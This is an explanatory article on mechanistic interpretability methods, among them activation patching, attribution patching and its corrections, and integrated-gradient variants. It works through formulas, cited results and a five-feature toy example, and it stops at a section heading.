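# Gradient attribution and search as ways to find the features that matter for a task

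## What it means for a feature to matter for a task

Gradient attribution and search are two ways to find the internal features of a neural network that a given task depends on. Gradient attribution scores all features at once, using the slope of the network's output with respect to each of them. In search, the researcher switches off a set of features, reruns the network, measures how well it still performs the task, and uses the result to choose the next set. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for such an explanation, which should let people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something useful, such as control the network better.

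Gradient attribution and search can rank the same features differently even when both are computed correctly, because "matters for the task" has more than one meaning.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, which its layers then transform. The values it computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, much of the computation passes through the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory. The model computes its logits, one raw score for every token that could come next, from the final state of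 this vector.

A feature here is a unit inside the model whose activity a researcher can read and change. Single neurons are poor candidates. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and that attention heads (the parts that move information between token positions) are polysemantic too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Switching off one such neuron disturbs several concepts at once, so the result is hard to interpret even when it is measured precisely.

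A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in more convenient units. It takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer vector z, then rebuilds the original from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the W's and b's are numbers adjusted during training. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual training loss as ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·L_reg(z). The first term grows with the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that favours solutions with few active entries in z. After training, the SAE expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction, together with its activation on a given token, is called a latent, and most of the features discussed here are latents.

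*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for a total of 425,984 latents. The same model has 239,616 neurons and only 234 coarser components, such as attention heads.

SAEs also rewrite activations imperfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that their SAEs missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They treated the missing part as one more unit, an error term, so that the latents and the error still add up to the original activation. Latents are popular, but the evidence that they are better units than neurons is mixed. Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated latents as much easier to interpret than neurons. But in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025)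 found SAE features no better than neurons for locating the variables that a task depends on. The definitions of importance are the same for both units.

### Measuring a task and intervening on it

To judge whether a feature matters for a task, we need a number for how well the model does the task. Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, where "The teacher" takes "is" and "The teachers" takes "are". Their metric was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", which equals the gap between the two logits. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit gap most among the common metrics. Components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the gap also add up, at least roughly. Probabilities are less suitable because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage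 point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit gap can also grow when an intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's.

A forward pass runs the model from tokens to logits, producing every activation and one value of the metric. A backward pass then applies the chain rule through the layers in reverse to get the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation. These two passes give a slope for every feature, whereas changing the features one at a time takes at least one run per feature. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, name this saving in computation as the main attraction of gradients.

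The most direct intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets a feature to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and reruns the model. Zero has no special meaning for a neuron, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, and setting a neuron to zero can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. This objection is weaker for SAE latents, since most latents are already at zero on most tokens.

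Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three forward passes:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, with one activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

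If the model outputs "Paris" in the third run but not the second, the answer depends on something the patched component carries. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it.

Patching gives the researcher more control than ablation over what varies. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, and patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. But the result depends on the second prompt, which Mueller and colleagues say largely defines the task. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, they compared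 corrupting the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's tokens with corrupting it by swapping in a similar subject. The noise produced a peak two to five times as high as the swap did on the same facts.

Researchers call a subset of the model's parts, or of the connections between them, a circuit if they believe that it carries out the task. To test the belief they keep the circuit, ablate everything else and see how much of the task survives. The bookkeeping for this comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, who showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. All of them start from a function that assigns a number to every subset of features. Let D be the set of all features and S any part of it. The kept-set value v(S) is the task metric when the researcher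 keeps the features in S and ablates all others. So v(D) is the full model's score, and v(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Faithfulness is the share of the distance between them that S recovers:

faithfulness(S) = (v(S) − v(∅)) / (v(D) − v(∅))

One circuit that Marks and colleagues inspected by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it recovered about a fifth of the distance. They also ran the opposite test, ablating a circuit and keeping the rest of the model. If the rest still does the task, the circuit is missing something.

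Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer, and ablating them raises the metric above the full model's score. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish finding the parts that maximize performance from finding the parts whose behaviour is closest to the full model's, including its mistakes. Earlier work had mixed these two goals. The score also depends on the ablation procedure. Experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the procedure often produced significantly different scores for the same circuit. A value of v(S) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the metric, inputs and replacement values used to compute it.

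### Three questions and two gaps

With v(S) in hand, the statement "feature i matters for the task" splits into three, each with its own quantity:

- **Slope.** How steeply does the metric respond to feature i now? This is the derivative of the metric with respect to the feature's activation, at the value it has on the current input.
- **Single removal.** What happens if feature i alone goes? This is v(D) − v(D∖{i}).
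- **Best set.** Which k features preserve the task best? This is the set S of size k with the highest v(S), and feature i matters if it is in that set.

People who want a small circuit usually want the best set, but they usually compute one of the other two because there are too many sets to test. In the Gemma experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example changed between the clean and the corrupted prompt. Even at the low end, removing each latent on its own takes 10,700 reruns, which is slow but possible. The same latents form 57 million pairs and about 200 billion triples, and a useful circuit may need dozens of latents.

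The slope can differ from the effect of removing a feature on its own because the slope describes an arbitrarily small change, while ablation moves the feature all the way to its replacement value. If the metric follows a straight line over that distance, the slope times the change gives the effect exactly. Attribution patching uses this product to estimate the result of activation patching without rerunning the model for each part. If the metric levels off below the feature's current activation, the slope is zero, but removing the feature still eliminates its whole contribution.

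The effects of single features may not predict the effect of a set, because features can interact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two parts, A and B, that feed a third. If the third part is active when either A or B is active, corrupting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still activates it. Each looks useless when tested alone, but corrupting both destroys the behaviour. If the third part is instead active only when both A and B are active, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring it back.

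Real models contain at least the redundant kind. In GPT-2 small, when researchers ablate certain attention heads that copy a name into the answer, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups restore about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so ablating one head at a time shows only the remaining 0.3.

Removing features one at a time can also make a feature look necessary when the task does not need it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a toy circuit with three parts that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One part carries the right answer, and the other two carry the same irrelevant bit, so they cancel out. Removing any one part corrupts the output, so each counts as necessary when tested alone. But removing both parts that carry the irrelevant bit leaves the output correct.

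In all of these cases, the effect of removing a single feature is measured exactly, without a gradient approximation. Exact ablation avoids the error of a local approximation, but it still doesn't capture how features interact. A more accurate estimate of single removals therefore cannot by itself identify the best set.

### A five-feature example

A small function is enough to show both redundant and jointly necessary features, and its best sets are known exactly:

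F = min(1, a + b) + max(0, c + d − 1) + 0.6e

Each of the five features is 1 when it is on and 0 when the researcher ablates it. Features a and b are redundant, since either one brings the first term to its maximum of 1. Features c and d are both necessary for the second term, which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Feature e adds 0.6 when it is on, regardless of the other features.

F is 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6 with every feature on and 0 with every feature ablated, so the faithfulness of a kept set S is v(S)/2.6. No feature lowers the total, so the highest-scoring set of a given size is also the closest to the full model. There are ten sets of three features and ten of two, few enough to check by hand.

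| Features kept | Best set | v(S) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | c, d and either a or b | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | e and either a or b | 1.6 | 0.62 |

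## Gradient scores and how far from the current point they hold

Gradient attribution estimates the result of an intervention without running it. Suppose a researcher wants to know what would happen to the task metric M if one feature moved from its current activation a to a new value a + δ. For zero ablation δ is −a, and for activation patching it is the difference between the feature's activations on the two prompts. The exact effect is

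Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion expresses the same quantity through derivatives at the current point:

Δ = M′(a)·δ + ½·M″(a)·δ² + higher-order terms

The gradient score keeps the first term, slope times change, and drops the rest, which is zero if M is a straight line between a and a + δ. For a feature made of many numbers, such as the output vector of an attention head, the slope is the gradient vector ∇M and the score is the dot product ∇M·δ.

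People used this formula to prune neural networks years before they used it to explain them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) credits Neel Nanda with the version that takes δ from a second prompt. He named it attribution patching in 2022.

### One backward pass for every feature

The saving comes from the chain rule. A small change in a feature affects the metric only through the layers after it, so the metric's slope with respect to that feature is a product of derivatives, one for each of those layers. A backward pass builds these products from the last layer to the first, reusing the part it has already computed for later layers when it reaches earlier features.

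The changes δ come from running the model on the two prompts, so Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for all the scores on a pair of prompts. Patching every neuron activation separately would take 2.7 billion forward passes on a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

The same backward pass can also score edges, where an edge is the contribution of one component's output to a later component's input. The later component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so the slope with respect to its input applies to every edge that ends there. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses this to find circuits, with a method called edge attribution patching. For each edge, the method multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the slope at the later component's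 input and averages over prompt pairs. It then sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k.

All the scores come from one pass, but each describes the effect of changing one feature alone. The formula has no term for interactions between features, so the first-order score of a set is the sum of its members' scores. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a version of this for a single activation vector. If a researcher splits the vector into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole vector. To first order, then, one part can have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the other parts together move the metric in the opposite direction.

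### What makes the error large

The largest term that the score omits is usually ½·M″·δ². It grows with the square of the change, so doubling δ doubles the score but quadruples this part of the error. The term is also proportional to the curvature, M″, so it can be small even for a large change if the metric is nearly straight, or even under strong curvature if the change is tiny.

The curvature at the starting point may be unrepresentative, though. Taylor's theorem also gives the exact error as ½·M″(ξ)·δ² for some point ξ between a and a + δ. So the metric can have almost no slope or curvature at a and still bend sharply before a + δ.

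This happens with attention. An attention head computes how much information each token takes from each earlier one. The score for an earlier token is the dot product of its key vector and the current token's query vector, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of that token's score, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1.

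Let s be that score, measured relative to the other tokens, so that the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = 6 the weight is 0.998. If patching the key moves s to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so multiplying the slope by the change in s predicts a drop of 0.015, more than thirty times too small. This formula overestimates the change when s moves from 0 to 6. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so it predicts a rise of 1.5, although the weight cannot exceed 1.

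On a completely flat stretch, the score is zero. This violates the requirement that any feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero score, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls sensitivity.

A badly chosen metric can cause this for every feature. KL divergence, a popular metric, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its slope with respect to every activation is zero there. Syed and colleagues avoided it for this reason and used task metrics such as the logit gap.

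### Correcting for saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for components that turn out to be important when actually patched but that attribution patching ranks low. These misses matter more than false alarms if a researcher uses the scores as a filter, because patching the top-ranked components one by one exposes the false alarms but leaves the misses untested. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, many of the misses were queries and keys whose patch changed some attention weight a lot, as one would expect from saturation.

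Their correction computes the attention step exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query it works like this:

1. Run the model on both prompts, storing the queries from the corrupted prompt and the keys and attention weights from the clean one.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that a real patch would produce.
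3. Subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the slope of the metric with respect to the weights.

In the example above, the product then uses a change of −0.498 instead of the plain gradient's −0.015. Keys are harder to handle because one key can affect the attention of every later token, and the compute needed for the obvious procedure grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square, since changing one key's score leaves the ratios among the other attention weights unchanged. Together, the two corrections take less compute than two forward passes.

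Gradient scores can also miss a component when its effects cancel. A component writes its output to the residual stream, and from there the output can reach the logits directly or through later layers that read it. The gradient sums the effects along these routes. Suppose the direct effect of a patch is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10 per cent too large in magnitude for the indirect effect, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. This is 90 per cent below the true total, so a component with a real effect drops far down the ranking.

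The remedy, GradDrop, in its basic form runs one backward pass for each layer, each time setting the gradient that flows through that layer to zero, and then averages the absolute values of the scores. Blocking one route keeps it from cancelling the other. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop recovered most clearly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, both of the cancelling routes were indirect.

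AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. For such averages, they recommend the query and key correction alone for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### How close the scores come to real patching

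Early evidence suggested that attribution patching was inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods edge by edge on a small model that completes Python docstrings. R², the share of the variance that a straight-line fit accounts for, was only 0.27, and they concluded that attribution patching overstated effects about twofold. For the worst outliers, they measured the metric at steps between the clean and corrupted activations. It rose less and less steeply, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change.

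Yet the same edge attribution patching scores recovered known circuits better than the search they approximate, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), on two of three tasks. ACDC, which tests edges by patching them and removes those that barely change the metric, did better on the other. Researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand for each task. Besides docstrings, the tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), where "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and Greater-Than, where the end of a date range must be later than its start.

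A method can recover a circuit without estimating each edge's effect accurately. It only has to put each edge on the right side of a cutoff, and a score that is wrong by the same factor for all edges still does that. The reference circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of whether a method is right. Attribution patching still left errors that real patching could remove, since running ACDC on the edges it had kept improved the docstring result further.

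Kramár and colleagues tested the rankings against real patching, rather than a hand-made circuit, on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer than any alternative they tried, including patching components in random order or in random groups. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. But they tested only the order of the components, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

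### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure the size of the errors and try to remove the largest part. For a component with activation vector a, they split the error in two:

Δ − ∇M·δ = ½·δᵀHδ + Φ,  |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of a. L₃ limits how fast H changes between a and a + δ. The first part of the error is quadratic in the size of δ and the remainder Φ is at most cubic, so the quadratic part dominates when δ is small. The bound assumes that H changes gradually, so it doesn't apply to a metric with a sharp kink.

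The Hessian for a vector with a thousand entries has a million entries, but the quadratic term needs only the product Hδ. To get it, the researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the resulting single number with respect to a. One more dot product with δ gives the quadratic term. Computing the Hessian-vector product takes one extra backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the whole procedure took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

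If the change is large, one such step may fall short or overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split δ into K equal steps and compute the slope and curvature again at the start of each. The bound on the error then shrinks with the square of K. For the attention weight in the earlier example, slope and curvature at 6 together predict a drop of 0.059, which is better than 0.015 but still far from 0.498. Five steps predict 0.488. Tanyel and Ayvaz use a method that needs less computation. They take the slope midway between the two states, where the quadratic errors of the two halves cancel. This predicts a drop of 0.271 for the attention weight. Averaging the slope over the whole path extends the same idea.

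Zhang and Wang tested the correction on IOI, Greater-Than and factual recall, using seven models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names, and the prompts for the other two tasks by putting a random token in one position. The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

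| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In the first three rows, the correction removes most of the error. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error, and five steps reduce it only slightly from its original level. The correction hardly helps on facts. Across the five models that Zhang and Wang tested on facts, between 32 and 64 per cent of the error remains after five steps.

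Curvature probably doesn't explain this error. Averaging the slope along the path of a single component should also converge on the component's exact effect, but it leaves almost the same error as the five-step correction. The errors are 63.9 per cent against 64.4 for the five-step correction on Pythia-410M, and 40.6 against 40.7 on Gemma-2-2B. Two different schemes would probably not agree so closely if the only problem were that five or ten steps are too few. Something else seems to separate the estimate from the measured effect on these prompts, but it isn't clear what.

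Zhang and Wang attribute the error mainly to the network downstream of the patched component, not to the component's own nonlinearity. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function f, and almost uncorrelated with it. They also found that correcting the scores with ½·f″·δ² made them much worse. But that formula leaves out how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output, so its failure doesn't rule out the activation function as a source of error.

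Their results for neurons suggest that it is a major one. In two Pythia models, the median error was about 35 per cent for neurons patched just before the activation function and 4 to 6 per cent for neurons patched just after it. Actually patching a neuron has the same effect at either point, but the metric is closer to linear in the neuron's output than in its input, which is why Kramár and colleagues had chosen to patch after the activation function. Their correction for queries and keys also computes the nearest nonlinearity exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest.

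Zhang and Wang also report that their correction is more accurate than AtP\*, with a median error of 1.0 per cent against 2.9 per cent for attention heads in Pythia-410M. This comparison is weak evidence because they had to rebuild AtP\* from its description, and their account of GradDrop doesn't match the layer-by-layer procedure that Kramár and colleagues define.

### Finding the scores to distrust

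The quadratic term is also useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the gradient score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

If R is well below 1, the first neglected term is small and the score is probably sound. If R is near 1, the error may be as large as the score itself. For the saturated attention weight, R is about 3, so the researcher would know to distrust the score, even though one correction step doesn't fix it.

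For example, one head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names in the IOI task. Real patching gives it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, which would exclude it from a circuit of 20 heads. Its R is 1.32. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which puts the head back in the circuit, although the estimate is still only about half the true effect.

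R is less reliable as a general detector of wrong scores. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the scores that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those flags were right.

The correction applies to one component at a time, which limits how much computation it can save. Zhang and Wang describe a fast version that runs a single Hessian-vector product for all components together and takes each component's share from the result. That share includes cross terms between the component and every other component that moves with it, which are not part of the effect of patching that component alone. Computing all the cross terms separately would require a number of products that grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and Wang leave the cross terms out of their analysis of individual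 effects.

### When a gradient is good enough

The plain gradient is fairly accurate for typical components. Its median error over all attention heads was between 4 and 7 per cent in four of the models that Zhang and Wang tested. The much larger errors in the table are for the five components with the largest effects, though the two measures are not directly comparable. For single SAE latents in GPT-2 small, scores and true effects were almost perfectly correlated. On the IOI task in the same model, attribution patching already found 19 of the 20 most important heads.

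Gradients work best for small components, because patching one neuron or head usually changes the residual stream only a little, while replacing a whole layer changes it a lot. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, since there are few enough to patch each one, and using the gradient to decide which smaller components to patch first. To check whether the gradient ranked any important components too low, they patch random subsets of the remaining ones and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

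There is a strong case for using gradients as a first pass, because they take little compute, score every component at once, and are often accurate when the change is small or moderate. Where they are inaccurate, a researcher can correct many of the errors or replace the scores with real measurements. However, the corrected scores and the measurements still only describe the effect of changing one component alone.

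### Scores for the five-feature example

The five-feature example has no approximation error to repair. The function is

F = min(1, a + b) + max(0, c + d − 1) + 0.6e

With all features on, a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in a or b has no effect and both have slope 0. The second term is above its threshold and has slope 1 in both c and d. With all features off, the first term is below its cap and has slope 1 in both a and b, while c + d − 1 is −1, which is below the threshold, so c and d have slope 0. The slope in e is 0.6 everywhere. Each feature changes by 1 between off and on, so its gradient score, counted as a contribution, equals its slope.

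| Feature | Score, all on | Exact loss from removing it | Score, all off | Exact gain from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a researcher wants three features, scoring from the all-on point selects c, d and e. This set has a value of 1.6, because the whole first term is lost without a or b. Scoring from the all-off point selects a, b and e, which also has a value of 1.6. Features a and b do the same job, and keeping both leaves no room for c and d together. The best set is c, d and either a or b, with a value of 2.0.

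Every gradient score in the table equals the exact effect of the corresponding single change. F is linear along each of these changes, so the locality of the Taylor expansion causes no error here, and neither a second-order correction nor running the ablations would change the scores. Both columns also add up to 2.6, the full value of F, so checking the total would not reveal a problem. The scores correctly measure the effect of removing one feature from the complete model or adding one to the empty model, but a set of three features lies between these two cases. There, a becomes valuable once b is gone, and c becomes worthless once d is gone.

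## Integrated gradients and the choice of path

A plain gradient score uses the slope at a single point, with either every feature on or every feature off. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the slope at many points between the actual activations and a baseline the researcher picks, such as all features at zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Others later adapted it to internal features.

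Let x be the list of actual feature values, x′ their values at the baseline, and M the task metric. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. The integral is the average slope in feature i along that line. The score is therefore still slope times change, but it uses the average slope instead of the slope at one point.

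### Completeness and saturation

The IG scores of all features add up to M(x) − M(x′), the total change in the metric. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and the proof is short. Let g(α) be the metric at the point α on the line, so that g(0) = M(x′) and g(1) = M(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂M/∂x_i

with every slope taken at the point α. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives M(x) − M(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores. The proof allows kinks in the metric, such as the corner in max(0, x), but not jumps.

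If only one feature differs between the baseline and the actual state, completeness assigns the whole change in the output to it. This rules out the zero scores that plain gradients give on flat stretches. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient score is zero. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives 1, the full change in f.

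In practice a sum over m steps, called a Riemann sum, replaces the integral:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂M/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which together give the slopes for all features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

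Too few steps can leave a large error. The saturated attention weight discussed earlier changes by 0.498 when its score s goes from 0 to 6. With s = 0 as the baseline, the formula gives 0.349 with five steps and 0.483 with fifty. Both estimates are too low because the formula uses the slope at the end of each step, where the curve is flatter. Using the slope at the middle of each step gives 0.498 with five steps.

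Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding up the scores, comparing the total with M(x) − M(x′), and using more steps if the two differ. This check catches numerical errors, but it can't show whether the method has divided the total sensibly among the features, because completeness fixes only the sum.

### Moving the inputs or the activations

The original integrated gradients method varies the inputs along a path. An internal feature's value depends on those inputs, so a researcher who wants to score the feature has to decide what to vary and how to account for the change in the feature itself.

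Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the straight line between inputs and measure how much of the attribution flows through a given internal unit. They call this quantity conductance. For a unit with activation y, the total is

Cond_y = ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

The first implementation of conductance needed custom gradient code and scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that total conductance equals IG computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations take as the inputs change. We can therefore compute it by multiplying, at each step, the output's gradient with respect to the hidden activations y by the change in y since the previous step, and adding up the products.

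In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined IG with edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, also moves the inputs. It blends the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model, because no text lies halfway between "The keys" and "The key". They run the model on a few blends of the clean and the corrupted prompt, average the slope at the receiving end of each edge, and multiply the average by the total change in the sending component's output. Five blends were enough in their experiments. KL divergence has zero slope in the unpatched run, but EAP-IG still works with it because the blended inputs move the model away from that point.

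EAP-IG and conductance differ only in how they account for the unit's change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes conductance as arguably the most principled version of IG for internal units, and EAP-IG as an approximation to it. The approximation is reasonable if the unit changes at a steady rate.

The EAP-IG formula can differ from conductance when an internal unit changes unevenly as the input moves along the path. Suppose a network has one input x, which moves from 0 to 1, one internal unit y = x², and the metric M = y². The metric rises by 1, all of it through y, so conductance gives y a score of 1. The EAP-IG formula multiplies y's total change, which is 1, by the average slope of M in y over even steps of x. That slope is 2y, or 2x², and its average is 2/3, so the formula gives y a score of about 0.67. This score is lower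 because the formula weights early and late slopes equally, although most of y's change comes late, when the slope is steep.

Marks and colleagues instead moved the activations in even steps, as if they were inputs, and used this to score SAE latents. In the small example, this gives the correct score of 1. It takes more compute than EAP-IG because each layer needs its own set of runs, and Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well.

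A researcher who moves the activations must still choose which ones to move together. If they move a single unit and let the model compute the others, completeness makes the unit's score equal to the exact effect of patching it. This removes the approximation error, but the score still measures only the effect of removing that unit alone. If they move all the units in a layer together, the units' scores add up to the effect of patching the whole layer.

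| Method | What the researcher moves | How the score counts the unit's change |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | Inputs, in a straight line | Step by step, each change times the slope there |
| EAP-IG | Inputs, in a straight line | Total change times the average slope |
| IG on activations | Activations, in a straight line | Total change times the average slope |
| EAP-GP | Activations, along a path that depends on the model | Total change times the average slope |

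### A path that avoids flat stretches

The last method in the table comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*. For one edge in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, they found that the slope was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the straight path. They argue that the straight line wastes steps in such regions and makes the scores unreliable.

EAP-GP therefore builds its path one step at a time, starting at the clean activation. Each step has a fixed length and goes in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between the model's output at the current point and its output at the corrupted activation. The score is the average slope at the points visited, multiplied by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

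The average in this formula should include flat stretches of the path, where the metric really doesn't change. In the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), sampling only the steep half of the path from 0 to 2 gives an average slope of 1 and a score of 2, twice the true change. On a curved path, a proper integral multiplies each slope by the movement in that step, as conductance does. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average slope by the whole change from start to end of the path, so its scores need not be complete.

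EAP-GP still found better circuits in the experiments. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 97.5 per cent of the edges removed, its circuit had a faithfulness of 80.1 per cent, against 62.4 for EAP-IG and 56.9 for plain edge attribution patching. On Greater-Than, all three scored above 96 per cent. As in the comparison with ACDC, scores can rank edges usefully even when their sizes are wrong. But EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for the plain gradient. Zhang and colleagues also found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which is hard to explain if the extra steps bring the scores closer to the true effects.

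### Whether averaging finds better circuits

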